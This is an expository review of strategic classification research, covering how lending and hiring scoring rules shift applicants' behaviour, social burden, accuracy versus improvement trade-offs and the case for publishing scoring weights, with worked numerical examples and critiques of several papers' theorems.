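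Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a case in which an institution can resist gaming better and also burden qualified people less. The institution announces several possible rules, one of which it will use. They measure the effort of changing one's features by the distance moved, and assume that people are cautious and make a change only if the result satisfies every announced rule. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A candidate who is good at both need not prepare, while one who is weak at both may decide that preparing is too much work.

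In artificial data with two features, a rule trained without considering how people would respond to it was 62.9 per cent accurate after they responded. A single rule trained to anticipate their responses was 88.4 per cent accurate. Announcing three possible rules raised accuracy to 99.2 per cent, with a lower burden than the single rule that anticipated responses. Each rule was a straight line, and three lines together can separate groups of people that one line cannot.

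If the real rule stays the same, adding ambiguity by listing more alternatives can only raise the burden. The burden can fall when the institution chooses the real rule and the alternatives together. In a second artificial dataset, it fell at first as the list grew, then rose again. Keeping only the threshold secret does not raise the best accuracy that the institution can reach. Hikri and Rosenfeld designed their artificial data to bring out the effect, and their results depend on people planning for the worst case. An applicant willing to gamble on one of the three rules would behave differently.

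A rule can also burden qualified people more than it needs to from the start. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) define the burden on a group as the share of its qualified members whom the rule rejects, multiplied by the average effort they would need to be accepted. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, they retrained a neural network several times, each time giving more weight to the qualified people who would need the most effort to be accepted. On the Adult dataset, a standard test in which a model predicts who has a high income, this cut the burden on the worst-off racial group from 4.56 to 3.01, while accuracy went from 0.81 to 0.82.

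This does not contradict Milli and colleagues, because Barrainkua and colleagues measured accuracy before anyone responds. Their original network also had plenty of room to improve, since it recognised only 27 per cent of the qualified people in the racial group where it did worst. The retrained network recognised at least 52 per cent in every group. A rule that accepts more people may also be easier to game, but the experiment did not test this. The study also tried a common fairness remedy, adjusting the decisions so that the network recognised qualified people equally often in each group. This did not reduce the burden, and with one method of finding the smallest change a person would need to make, it raised the burden on the worst-off racial group from 6.25 to 11.20.

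### Black and white borrowers

Milli and colleagues also define the *social gap* as the burden on one group minus the burden on another, and prove that in two situations it grows as the threshold rises.

In one of them, the qualified members of a group tend to look less qualified than qualified members of the other group. For example, an employer might treat grammatical errors in a job application as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who is not a native speaker makes some errors anyway, so the employer rates them lower than an equally careful native speaker.

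To see whether this happens in lending, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The data record whether each borrower later went at least 90 days without paying a debt. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers along the whole scale. Milli and colleagues then assumed that raising a score costs everyone the same fixed amount α per point. With every value of α they tried, the gap in burden between Black and white borrowers who repaid widened as the threshold rose.

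The costs in this study are assumptions. Nobody observed what borrowers spent on raising their scores, or whether they tried to raise them at all. With a fixed cost per point, the gap at threshold τ is

G(τ) = α ∫₀^τ [F_Black(s) − F_white(s)] ds,

where F(s) is the share of a group's repaying borrowers who score s or less. Since that share is higher for Black borrowers, the gap has to widen as τ rises, and α only sets its size. The evidence in the study is therefore the difference in scores, which is real data. How much it costs people, in money or effort, is still unknown.

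The gap also grows when the two groups have the same features but one has higher costs for every change. If its costs are κ times as high, the gap is κ − 1 times the other group's burden. In the earlier example, a group with 50 per cent higher costs would have an extra burden of 0.083 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.281 at 0.75. Milli and colleagues think Black borrowers face higher costs, since one way to reduce debt is to earn more and Black workers earn less on average. They also simulated this with the credit scores, again with assumed costs, and the gap grew faster.

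The finding that the gap widens is less robust than the basic trade-off. If we measure the value qualified people get from acceptance minus the effort they spend, the disadvantaged group is still never better off than the other, but the difference between the groups doesn't necessarily grow as the threshold rises.

Burdens can also be unequal between individuals. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that a fixed threshold violates *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. In the example with a threshold of 0.75, an applicant with a true chance of 0.51 spends 0.96 and gets the loan. An applicant with a chance of 0.49 gives up, because they would have to spend 1.04, more than the loan is worth.

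### When responses change who repays

All this assumes that responding to the rule never makes anyone a better borrower. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the rule also helps unqualified people improve. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines that case and finds that a bank can make both itself and its applicants better off by anticipating their responses.

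In Góis and colleagues' model, income causally affects repayment, while education predicts it only because something the bank cannot see, such as family background, influences both education and repayment. At a middling income, background can determine whether an applicant repays. They assume that background matters only within a limited range of incomes, that more income never makes repayment less likely, and that everyone in the range can raise their income to the top of it. The bank can then ignore education and set its income threshold at the top of the range. After people respond, anyone who reaches the threshold will repay whatever their background, and anyone still below it would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes.

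The rule also keeps working if people are willing to spend more than the bank expected, whereas a rule that puts weight on education makes more mistakes.

A perfectly accurate bank need not be good for applicants. Góis and colleagues first suppose that people care only about getting the loan and about the effort it takes. They prove that people then lose on average when the bank starts to anticipate their responses, even though income really does cause repayment. The result changes only when a default also hurts the borrower, for example because they lose their home. People gain on average if the harm from a default is greater than

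The burden a rule places on people can be compared with the defaults it prevents. The burden is the extra effort people make, plus the value of a loan multiplied by the share of people who lose one. This total is divided by the share of people who would have defaulted but now either repay or get no loan.

Góis and colleagues consider a case where income is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and a loan is worth 0.5. Half of the applicants have a favourable background and can repay if their income is at least −0.5. The other half need an income of at least 0. The table compares the bank's best rule when it assumes that applicants won't respond to the rule and its best rule when it anticipates their responses. The second rule accepts incomes of 0 and above. The social burden can be calculated from the same numbers.

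| | Bank ignores responses | Bank anticipates responses |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 87.25% | 75% |
| Applicants who get a loan and default | 16.16% | 0% |
| Average effort | about 0.055 | 0.0625 |
| Social burden | about 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Average gain to applicants if a default does them no harm | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Average gain to applicants if a default costs them 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

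Applicants prefer the stricter rule on average when a default costs them at least about 0.43. That is less than the loan is worth, so even a borrower who defaults may gain slightly overall. Applicants still do better on average under the stricter rule because the lenient one leads many people to raise their income just enough to get the loan but not enough to repay it. Under the stricter rule, some of them raise their income further and become good borrowers.

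The social burden rises here too, about sevenfold. People with a favourable background and an income between −0.5 and 0 could already repay, but the bank cannot tell who they are, so it requires all of them to earn more before it lends to them. Góis and colleagues show that other benefits can outweigh this burden on qualified people, but they do not remove it. About 6 per cent of applicants also miss out on the benefits. They would have raised their income, got a loan and repaid it under the lenient rule, but they cannot reach the stricter threshold.

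The evidence comes from simulations. In one set of tests, Góis and colleagues took real incomes and ages from a public credit dataset but generated each person's background and repayment by computer. They explain that real data cannot show how the same person would have repaid after a change that never happened. They show that a bank and its applicants can both gain. How often both do depends on how much a default harms a borrower compared with the value of the loan, and on how many people are able to reach the stricter threshold. Nobody has measured either in this setting.

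### Accurate predictions of a bad outcome

Góis and colleagues' bank makes no mistakes after people respond, but its applicants may be better or worse off as a result. Accuracy after people respond is therefore a poor guide to whether the outcome is desirable. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the older question of whether anyone can correctly predict an event that the prediction influences. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a public forecast and can make it wrong. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that there are forecasts that remain correct after people react, but did not show how to find them.

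Perdomo gives an efficient method for making *calibrated* predictions, meaning that among people given a 70 per cent chance of an outcome, about 70 per cent turn out to have it. In his setting, a prediction changes the outcome but not the person's features, as when a school gives extra help to students whom a model rates as likely to fail. The method works even if people's chances jump suddenly at some level of the prediction, which earlier methods did not allow.

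He then shows that such predictions can be nearly useless. Suppose that when a bank predicts a chance p of repayment, the true chance becomes p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. If the bank alternates at random between predicting 0.5 and a number just above it, half of the borrowers repay, so the predictions pass a calibration check. But their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any constant prediction could produce here. If the bank instead predicted 0 for everyone, or 1 for everyone, the error would be 0.01.

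Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must both match outcomes and steer them. In his example, if a bank predicts 0, one borrower in a hundred repays, and if it predicts 1, ninety-nine do. Both predictions have an error of 0.01, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

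## Can one rule be best for the decision-maker, society and individuals at once?

Since equally accurate rules can leave people in very different positions, a bank that cares about its applicants cannot rely on accuracy alone. Ideally it would find one rule that makes the most accurate decisions, raises people's chances of repaying as far as possible, makes nobody less qualified and under-rates nobody. Xie and Zhang set out the conditions under which, they argue, a bank can count on having such a rule. According to their Theorem 4.1, when people have information level K, decision-maker welfare, social welfare and agent welfare can all reach their maximum together, whatever the population and whatever the cost of change, if and only if

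- the qualification h is a polynomial of order K or lower, and
- h belongs to the class of rules from which the bank can choose.

Under these conditions, the rule f = h harms nobody and under-rates nobody, but it does not always produce the largest improvement. Examples with a single feature are enough to show why.

### What each condition does

The order of a polynomial is its highest power, so a linear h has order 1. If a feature helps up to a point and then hurts, the simplest polynomial that fits has order 2, and people need K = 2.

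Xie and Zhang start with accuracy to prove the "only if" part. If the score differs from h for people with certain features, the rule is wrong about everyone in a population where everybody has those features. A rule that is the most accurate for every possible population must therefore equal h everywhere, so h must be among the available rules. This step concerns the accuracy of scores rather than decisions, since a rule can make accurate decisions without matching h.

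Once the bank deploys f = h, people respond to h itself. Xie and Zhang argue that anyone who fails to find the true best response misses the largest possible improvement, so everyone must know enough to find it. That brings in Proposition 3.3, their result that level K is enough only for polynomials of order K or lower. With K = 2 and one feature, the Taylor expansion shows why:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)(x′ − x) + ½ f″(x)(x′ − x)².

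This expression contains no power above 2, so it can reproduce the whole score only if the score has no higher power either. In that case, the terms the person leaves out are all zero and the copy is exact. The same reasoning works for any K and any number of features.

In their one-sentence proof of the "if" part, Xie and Zhang state that the bank can deploy f = h when both conditions hold, and conclude that this maximizes every kind of welfare.

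The condition on the available rules fails whenever the bank's formula is too simple to capture the true relationship. Xie and Zhang give the example of a company that may use only straight-line scores, although applicants' fitness for the job rises with their ability and then falls as they become overqualified, so no line scores everyone correctly. With five applicants, the most accurate line is not the one that improves them the most.

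The bank must also know h, and past records may mislead it about cause and effect. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) shows how a decision-maker can learn from changes in its own rule. If a university varies its admission rule without regard to applicants' backgrounds, the resulting changes in applicants' features are also unrelated to background. The university first estimates how each rule change shifts those features, then how the shifts affect later grades. The paper tests this method on simulated admissions in which test scores had no effect on college grades. Ordinary regression wrongly found an effect because background influenced both scores and grades, while the paper's method avoided this error.

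### When people know only the slope

Xie and Zhang's Example 4.3 shows what can happen when K is too low. A company is hiring for a junior post, and an applicant with ability x, between 0 and 1, has qualification

h(x) = 4x(1 − x).

Qualification, h(x) = 4x(1 − x), peaks at ability x = 0.5. The company deploys f = h, so its scores are exactly right. Suppose all applicants have ability 0.4, which makes their qualification 0.96. The slope of the score at 0.4 is 4 − 8 × 0.4 = 0.8. With K = 1, the applicants expect a score of 0.64 + 0.8x′ at any new ability x′. If the cost of moving is (x′ − x)², they move by half the slope, from 0.4 to 0.8. Their qualification falls to 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. The company's rule is perfectly accurate and under-rates nobody, yet every applicant is less qualified than before.

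The same pattern holds for starting points other than 0.4. Under this rule and cost, people move past the peak and end up three times as far from it as they began, unless they reach the end of the scale first. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, average qualification falls from 0.67 to 0.22.

The damage depends on how much effort a change takes. The next table keeps everyone at 0.4 and varies that effort. The top row shows Xie and Zhang's result for K = 1, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

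| Cost of change | Ability after responding, K = 1 | Qualification, K = 1 | Ability after responding, K = 2 | Qualification, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x′ − x)² | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.998 |
| 2(x′ − x)² | 0.60 | 0.960 | 0.467 | 0.996 |
| 4(x′ − x)² | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.990 |
| 5(x′ − x)² | 0.48 | 0.998 | 0.444 | 0.988 |

Applicants with K = 2 always stop short of the peak. They know where it is, but close to it a little more ability adds almost nothing to the score, so they stop when the gain no longer justifies the effort. In the two lower rows, applicants who know only the slope become better qualified than those who know the whole curve. They overestimate the benefit of further effort, and when improving is hard, this mistake brings them closer to the peak.

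The top row casts doubt on the theorem. With K = 2, both of the theorem's conditions hold and f = h raises qualification by 0.038, but a straight line with a slope of 0.2 would move the same applicants exactly to 0.5 and raise qualification by 0.04. The company can choose that line if it can choose any quadratic.

For a particular population, a rule can also reach every goal when the theorem's conditions fail. If all applicants have ability 0.4 and know only the slope, the company could use

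f(x) = 0.72 + x(1 − x).

This rule gives them the correct score of 0.96, and its slope of 0.2 moves them exactly to the peak. It would give the wrong score to anyone whose ability is not 0.4 or 0.6. When abilities cover the whole range, the company cannot choose the slope separately, because scoring everyone correctly determines it everywhere.

### Which pairs of goals go together

Xie and Zhang also ask when two goals can reach their best together, again whatever the population and the costs.

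| Pair | Xie and Zhang's condition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and agent welfare | The bank can choose h as its rule |
| Accuracy and improvement | Both conditions of Theorem 4.1 |
| Accuracy and safety | Both conditions of Theorem 4.1 |
| Improvement and safety | Both conditions of Theorem 4.1, or a rule that always points people towards higher qualification |
| Social welfare and agent welfare | Both conditions of Theorem 4.1, or a rule that under-rates nobody and gives people the same incentives as the rule with the largest improvement |

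Accuracy and agent welfare are easy to reconcile. By Proposition 4.4, f = h achieves both, regardless of how people respond or what they know, because both are measured before anyone responds. Proposition 4.5 concerns accuracy and social welfare, which Xie and Zhang consider the hardest pair to reconcile.

Even accuracy and agent welfare, the pair that is easy to reconcile, can conflict in practice. In Xie and Zhang's experiments, giving more weight to agent welfare in training made the rule less accurate on all three datasets. This is probably because their logistic regression cannot match h exactly, so raising the scores of under-rated people also raises the scores of others whom the rule already rated correctly or too high.

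The pair is also easy to reconcile only because agent welfare is measured by under-rating. If people want to be accepted, an accurate rule serves some of them and not others. Góis and colleagues prove this for people who cannot change their features. They show that a new rule makes the bank more accurate on qualified people exactly when it makes those people better off, and more accurate on unqualified people exactly when it makes them worse off. The bank can become more accurate on unqualified people only by rejecting some it used to accept.

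### A steeper rule improves people more

The next two checks are not from Xie and Zhang's paper. The first uses a simple case with one feature x between 0 and 1, h(x) = 0.5x, and a cost of (x′ − x)². The bank can choose any straight line that stays between 0 and 1. Since h is such a line and has order 1, both conditions of the theorem hold for anyone with K = 1.

The rule f = h has a slope of 0.5, so people who start at or below 0.5 move up by 0.25 and their qualification rises by 0.125. Under the steeper rule f = x, they move up by 0.5 and their qualification rises by 0.25. People who start above 0.5 reach the top of the scale before moving the full 0.5 under the steeper rule, but they still improve at least as much as under f = h. The accurate rule, f = h, therefore does not maximize improvement.

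The table shows the averages when applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bank accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5.

| | f = h = 0.5x | f = x |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before people respond | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Improvement | 0.109 | 0.188 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 |
| Agent welfare | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | 0.052 | 0.167 |
| Improvement minus effort | 0.057 | 0.021 |

The steeper rule achieves the best possible improvement, safety and agent welfare, and falls short only on accuracy. It scores people too high, so the bank accepts applicants whose chance of repaying is as low as 25 per cent.

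The mistake in the proof is the step from "best response" to "largest improvement". People who respond to h choose the change with the largest gain after subtracting their effort, so they stop improving once further progress would take more effort than it is worth to them. A bank can get them to improve further by exaggerating the reward.

In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) study rules that predict an outcome, such as the accident costs of a car insurer's customers, from a weighted sum of features. They treat accurate prediction and better outcomes as separate objectives and warn that the two may be "mutually non-satisfiable". They also require the squared weights to sum to at most 1, because otherwise a decision-maker could improve outcomes without limit by increasing the weights.

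### Limiting the weights does not restore the theorem

In the second check, the theorem still fails even though a limit on the weights removes the advantage of a steeper rule. Suppose a lender looks at how much card debt people have paid off and how much they have saved. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.8, which form a vector of length 1. Changing the two features by d₁ and d₂ takes effort ½(d₁² + 4d₂²), so saving is harder than paying off debt. In the notation of Bechavod and colleagues, the cost matrix is diag(1, 4).

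| | True weights | Weights with the largest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on debt paid off | 0.6 | 0.949 |
| Weight on savings | 0.8 | 0.316 |
| Change in debt paid off | 0.6 | 0.949 |
| Change in savings | 0.2 | 0.079 |
| Improvement | 0.52 | 0.632 |

The lender gets about a fifth more improvement by shifting weight to the feature that people can change easily, even though savings matter more for repayment. But it misjudges people as a result. Someone with savings of 1 and no debt paid off has a true quality of 0.8 and gets a score of only 0.316. (Quality in this model is a rating that can exceed 1, not a probability.)

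The figures follow from Lemma 3.3 of Bechavod and colleagues. Their model has two groups, each of which knows only some of the weights. If w\* is the list of true weights, the rule with the largest total improvement points in the direction

(Π₁A₁⁻¹ + Π₂A₂⁻¹) w\*.

A₁ and A₂ are the two groups' cost matrices, and Π₁ and Π₂ remove whatever each group cannot learn about. With one group that knows everything, the direction is A⁻¹w\*, which is each true weight divided by the difficulty of changing that feature. Dividing 0.6 by 1 and 0.8 by 4 gives 0.6 and 0.2, and scaling these to length 1 gives the weights in the table.

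The best weights can differ from the true ones even when all features are equally hard to change, because groups may know about different features. Bechavod and colleagues give an example with three such features, whose true weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group knows about the first and third features, the other about the second and third. The true weights produce a total improvement of 1.11. Equal weights produce 1.15, because both groups respond to the weight on the third feature, while only one group responds to each of the other weights.

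Bechavod and colleagues state immediately after the lemma that, in the linear case, the rule that maximizes improvement does not, in general, equal w\*. Xie and Zhang present their theorem as an extension of this work to curved scores, but they credit it with showing that f = h maximizes both accuracy and improvement in the linear case. The conflict between accuracy and improvement exists even without curved scores or limited information, though both make it worse, as Example 4.3 shows.

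A lender can also use a weighted average of the two rules, an option Bechavod and colleagues consider. In the savings example, the halfway rule produces an improvement of 0.576, midway between 0.52 under the accurate rule and 0.632 under the rule with the largest improvement. The error in each person's score is half as large as under the rule with the largest improvement, so the squared error is a quarter as large. A small move away from the accurate rule therefore loses little accuracy relative to the improvement it brings. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, study a related compromise, in which the decision-maker must also encourage desirable changes fairly across different people. They prove limits on how much the decision-maker loses for a given standard of fairness, and they find a trade-off between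 fairness and accuracy in real datasets.

### Assumptions that would make the theorem true

The simplest fix is to subtract effort from improvement. People who respond exactly to f = h choose the x′ that maximizes h(x′) − c(x, x′), their qualification minus their effort, so no other rule can give anyone a better result on this measure. The theorem's "if" part then holds for every population and every cost function. In the example with h = 0.5x, average improvement minus effort is 0.057 under the accurate rule and 0.021 under the steeper one. In the savings example, it is 0.26 under the true weights and 0.17 under the weights that produce the largest improvement.

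This repair makes a value judgement by treating one unit of qualification as worth exactly as much as one unit of effort. If society values qualification twice as highly, perhaps because defaults also hurt other people, the best rule has to make people maximize 2h(x′) − c(x, x′). In the one-feature example, that rule is f = x. How steep the rule should be therefore depends on how much a rise in qualification is worth compared with the effort behind it, which can't be determined from accuracy.

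Leaving effort out, as Xie and Zhang do, requires much stronger assumptions. The score and h must both be linear, and everyone must know all the weights. All features must be equally hard to change, and the true weights must already be as large as allowed. Lemma 3.3 then recovers the true weights. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a related result for a planner who can see only some features. If effort depends only on how far the features move, the best linear score follows the true weights of the visible features, scaled up to the largest length allowed. The result also holds for a curved h that always rises with a weighted sum of the features.

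Even these assumptions fail when people care only about reaching a threshold. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose savings and income matter equally for repayment, nobody has any savings, and incomes are spread evenly between −1 and 1 around the average. People will move at most 0.1 to get a loan. If the lender asks only for savings of 0.1, everybody saves that much. If it weighs savings and income equally, to match their true importance, only about 7 per cent of people are close enough to the threshold to make an effort. The first rule produces 20 times as much improvement, but afterwards everyone meets it, so it no longer helps the lender tell good borrowers from bad ones.

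The theorem can also hold by luck. If moving from x to x′ costs 4(x′ − x)² and the hiring rule is f = 4x(1 − x), applicants who know only the rule's slope all move exactly to its peak, wherever they start, and no rule could improve them more. A company would have to know its applicants' costs to rely on this.

Other researchers change the goal instead. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, a 2026 thesis, counts how many people end up both qualified and accepted, and how many unqualified people the rule accepts. It includes a proof that, in a linear model where people can game as well as improve, some linear rule classifies everyone correctly and leads everyone who is able to qualify to do so. The conflict disappears partly because the measure gives no credit for raising people above the level they need. *Classification in Equilibrium*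 (2025) shows that an institution that maximizes accuracy may benefit from making one group comply more with a standard and another comply less. Some other goals, including ones that put more weight on precision (the share of accepted people who are qualified), rule this out.

### What remains without those assumptions

If the bank can deploy f = h and people respond to it exactly, three of the four goals are still at their best. The scores are correct, so nobody is under-rated, and nobody becomes less qualified. People can stay where they are without effort, so they move only if h(x\*) − c(x, x\*) is at least h(x). Their qualification must therefore rise by at least as much as the effort they spend. This holds for any population, cost function and shape of h. Bechavod and colleagues had already proved for the linear case that the accurate rule harms no group when everyone knows the full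 rule. They point out that this gives even a mostly self-interested bank a reason to be open about its rule.

Safety is sometimes possible without full knowledge. If h is a logistic curve that rises with a weighted sum of the features, the theorem's conditions fail for every K. But people with K = 1 still know which direction raises the weighted sum, and any move that seems worthwhile to them raises it, so their qualification rises too. Accuracy and safety are therefore compatible in a case that Xie and Zhang exclude. The danger in Example 4.3 arises because h rises and then falls.

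Harris and colleagues give another reason to use the true weights, which is that similar people then receive similar ratings. They consider two people similar if both start with the same values on the features that affect the outcome and are equally able to improve them. Under any other weights, two similar people can receive very different ratings if one of them finds it easier to change a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

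A decision-maker can achieve more improvement and still decide accurately if it gives up correct scores. Return to the company that hires people with h(x) = 4x(1 − x), a threshold of 0.5 and applicants who know only the slope. With the cost (x′ − x)², it could use the rule

f(x) = 0.375 + x(1 − x).

This rule and h both give a score of 0.5 at abilities of about 0.146 and 0.854, so they lead to the same decisions about everyone. The rule's slope is 1 − 2x, and half of that is the distance from x to the peak at 0.5. All applicants therefore move to an ability of 0.5 and become fully qualified, whereas f = h would have left nearly all of them worse qualified.

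Accuracy, improvement and safety are then all at their best for every population, although K is too low for the theorem to apply. But agent welfare suffers, and is −0.18 if abilities are spread evenly. An applicant with ability 0.4, for example, has a qualification of 0.96 but receives a score of 0.615. The applicant still gets the job, but an employer who also used the score to set starting pay would offer too little.

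## Can average qualifications rise while some people end up worse off?

Average qualifications can rise while some people end up worse off, because large gains for some can outweigh losses for others. Xie and Zhang show this in their Example 4.2, which uses the same junior post as before, with qualification h(x) = 4x(1 − x) and a peak at an ability of 0.5. This time the company can only use a straight-line score. Four of the five applicants have abilities below the peak, and the fifth is above it.

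### One line for five applicants

The example has no numbers, so suppose the abilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and that moving from x to x′ takes effort equal to (x′ − x)². Under a straight-line scoring rule, everyone moves the same distance d, which is half the line's slope. The total change in qualification is then 8d − 20d². This is largest at d = 0.2, so a slope of 0.4 improves these applicants' total qualification most.

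| Ability before | Ability after | Qualification before | Qualification after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.84 | +0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | +0.32 |
| 0.3 (two applicants) | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.00 | +0.16 each |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 | −0.32 |

Average qualification rises by 0.16, but the fifth applicant goes from an excellent fit to a mediocre one, even though she understood the rule correctly. The rule is a straight line, so its slope is all she needs to work out how a change affects her score. If the score is 0.3 + 0.4x, moving raises hers from 0.54 to 0.62 for an effort of 0.04, so the move is worth it to her. In Example 4.3, by contrast, the rule was accurate, and people lost out because they knew only its slope.

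Among these five people, a rising line harms the fifth applicant and a falling line harms the other four. Only a flat line harms nobody, but then nobody improves. As a compromise, the company could halve the slope to 0.2, which keeps three-quarters of the average gain and cuts the fifth applicant's loss from 0.32 to 0.12. A company that looked only at the average would have no reason to do this.

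Xie and Zhang found the same problem in their synthetic data, where h is also quadratic. Rules trained for improvement without a separate penalty for harm never became perfectly safe.

### Learning about the rule from friends

A whole group can also be harmed, even when h is not hump-shaped. Bechavod and colleagues show this in a model where both the score and the true quality are weighted sums of features. The bank keeps its weights secret. The first applicants in each social circle apply with the features they have and receive scores. Later applicants collect their friends' features and scores and fit a linear regression. If several sets of weights fit equally well, they choose the one with the smallest weights, because they don't want to spend effort on a change that may not count.

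People therefore learn nothing about how a feature affects the score if everyone in their circle has the same value for it. If income and savings always rise together within the circle, members learn how the two together affect the score, but not how much each contributes.

Example 4.1 in the paper contains only matrices, but lending can illustrate them. The two features are card borrowing and income, and only income affects quality. One circle consists of office workers. Those who go out a lot borrow more and earn less, so higher borrowing always comes with lower income in this circle. The other circle consists of market traders, who all earn the same and differ only in how much they borrow.

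The circles also differ in what happens when someone borrows less. An office worker who stays in can do overtime, so cutting borrowing makes it easier to earn more. The traders buy their stock on credit cards, so cutting borrowing makes it harder to keep up their income. If d₁ is the change in borrowing and d₂ the change in income, the effort is

- ½(d₁² + 4d₁d₂ + 5d₂²) for an office worker, and
- ½(4d₁² − 8d₁d₂ + 8d₂²) for a trader.

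The middle term links the two features. It makes opposite changes cheap for office workers and expensive for traders.

Suppose the bank wants to maximise the sum of the two groups' average improvements. The squares of its weights can sum to at most 1. By Lemma 3.3, the best weights are about −0.64 on borrowing and 0.77 on income. Borrowing does no harm in itself, but penalising it gets the office workers to earn more. They cut their borrowing by 4.93 and raise their income by 2.11. The traders, who can see only the penalty, cut their borrowing by 0.32, and their income falls by 0.16.

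Total improvement is 1.95, although the traders are now worse borrowers. With the true weights, 0 and 1, the office workers would have improved by 1.5 and the traders would have had no reason to change anything. The bank gains the extra 0.45 by using weights that leave the traders worse off.

### When no group loses

Bechavod and colleagues prove that the rule that produces the largest total improvement harms neither group if the groups' information does not overlap. For example, one group might learn only about income and the other only about savings. The weight on income then affects only the first group, so the bank can set it entirely for that group's benefit.

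They also state that neither group loses if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, and conclude that differences in information cannot cause harm without differences in costs. That conclusion is too broad, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose each circle knows what it knew before, but every change is equally hard for everyone, with an effort of ½(d₁² + d₂²). Suppose also that borrowing helps a little, perhaps because it builds a repayment record, so that the true weights are 0.2 on borrowing and 1 on income. The weights that produce the largest total improvement are now −0.45 and 0.89. The office workers improve by 0.54. The traders again see only a penalty on borrowing, so they borrow less and their quality falls by 0.09.

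The error is in the last step of the proof, which assumes that a matrix with no negative eigenvalues is positive semidefinite, meaning that it can never turn a gain into a loss. This is true of symmetric matrices, but the product of two circles' information matrices is usually not symmetric. The result holds if both circles know the same things, or if each knows the exact weights on some features and nothing about the rest. It can fail when a circle knows only how two features count in combination, as the office workers do.

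### Why openness can serve both sides

The remaining safeguard is for the bank to use the true weights and publish them. The table compares this with the alternatives, using the original example. In the second row, the bank recalculates its weights to suit applicants who know the full rule.

| Weights | What applicants know | Office workers | Traders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total improvement | What their circle reveals | +2.11 | −0.16 | 1.95 |
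| Largest total improvement | The full rule | +2.21 | −0.06 | 2.15 |
| True weights | What their circle reveals | +1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| True weights | The full rule | +1.00 | +0.25 | 1.25 |

The last row is the only one in which both groups gain. As before, people who fully know an accurate rule don't make changes that lower their quality. Openness without accuracy is not enough, since the traders still lose in the second row. The safest option also has the smallest total improvement of the four.

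An accurate rule can also make some applicants less qualified if the lender doesn't publish it. Suppose the true weights are 0.2 on current income and 1 on vocational training, and working longer hours leaves less time to train. The office workers' effort formula describes this trade-off if d₁ is now the change in income and d₂ the change in training. Applicants whose friends differ only in income will raise their income by 1 and reduce their training by 0.4, so their quality falls by 0.2. If the lender publishes both weights, the same applicants will reduce their income by 1 and increase their training by 0.6, so their quality rises by 0.4.

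Bechavod and colleagues rule out this kind of harm by assuming that the changes a group understands do not make other changes easier or harder. Under that assumption, the accurate rule harms nobody even if it stays secret. If the rule with the largest total improvement also harms nobody, any weighted average of the two rules is harmless too.

A lender that cares mainly about accuracy can therefore have its own reasons to publish its scoring weights. In the training example, good customers become worse if the weights are secret and better if they are published. Publishing also doesn't reduce the lender's accuracy in this model, because quality changes exactly as the true weights predict. The argument is weaker for a bank that scores people on factors that merely correlate with repayment, since applicants could use the published weights to raise their scores without becoming more likely to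 repay.

### Partial explanations

Few banks would publish a complete model, and most applicants couldn't use one. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, ask what a decision-maker can safely disclose instead. They consider explanations that are simplified copies of the rule, which people treat as the real one. Such a copy must never exaggerate the benefit of a change that would improve the score, or some people will put more effort into the change than it is worth. Taylor expansions, which people use in Xie and Zhang's model, can exaggerate this benefit, and so can LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining predictions.

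Vo and colleagues recommend telling each person about one specific change and the score it would bring. The person can weigh the gain against the effort and decide whether to make the change, so nobody who follows the advice ends up worse off on balance. Vo and colleagues assume that people won't try other changes, which seems reasonable when experiments are expensive.

However, they use "harm" to mean a loss after counting score and effort, whereas safety concerns qualification. If the company tells the fifth job applicant that an ability of 0.8 would raise her score from 0.54 to 0.62, the advice is honest and worth following, but following it would make her a worse fit for the job. To protect her, the company would also have to check how its recommendation affects h.

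### The credit and income data

Bechavod and colleagues tested their model on two public datasets, one on credit card defaults in Taiwan and one on incomes, called Adult. They estimated the true weights from the data and split people by characteristics such as age, education and marital status. These groups stood in for social circles, a choice they attribute to "folklore ideas" about how people choose their friends. They assumed that each group understands only the five directions in which its members' features vary most, and that every feature is equally hard to change.

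The *information overlap proxy* measures how differently two groups see the rule. It is the distance between the part of the true weights that one group can learn and the part that the other can learn, so despite its name, a larger value means less overlap. When all changes are equally hard, the gap in improvement between the groups can't exceed this distance. The table shows the gap and the distance for the rule with the largest total improvement.

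| Groups | Gap in improvement | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
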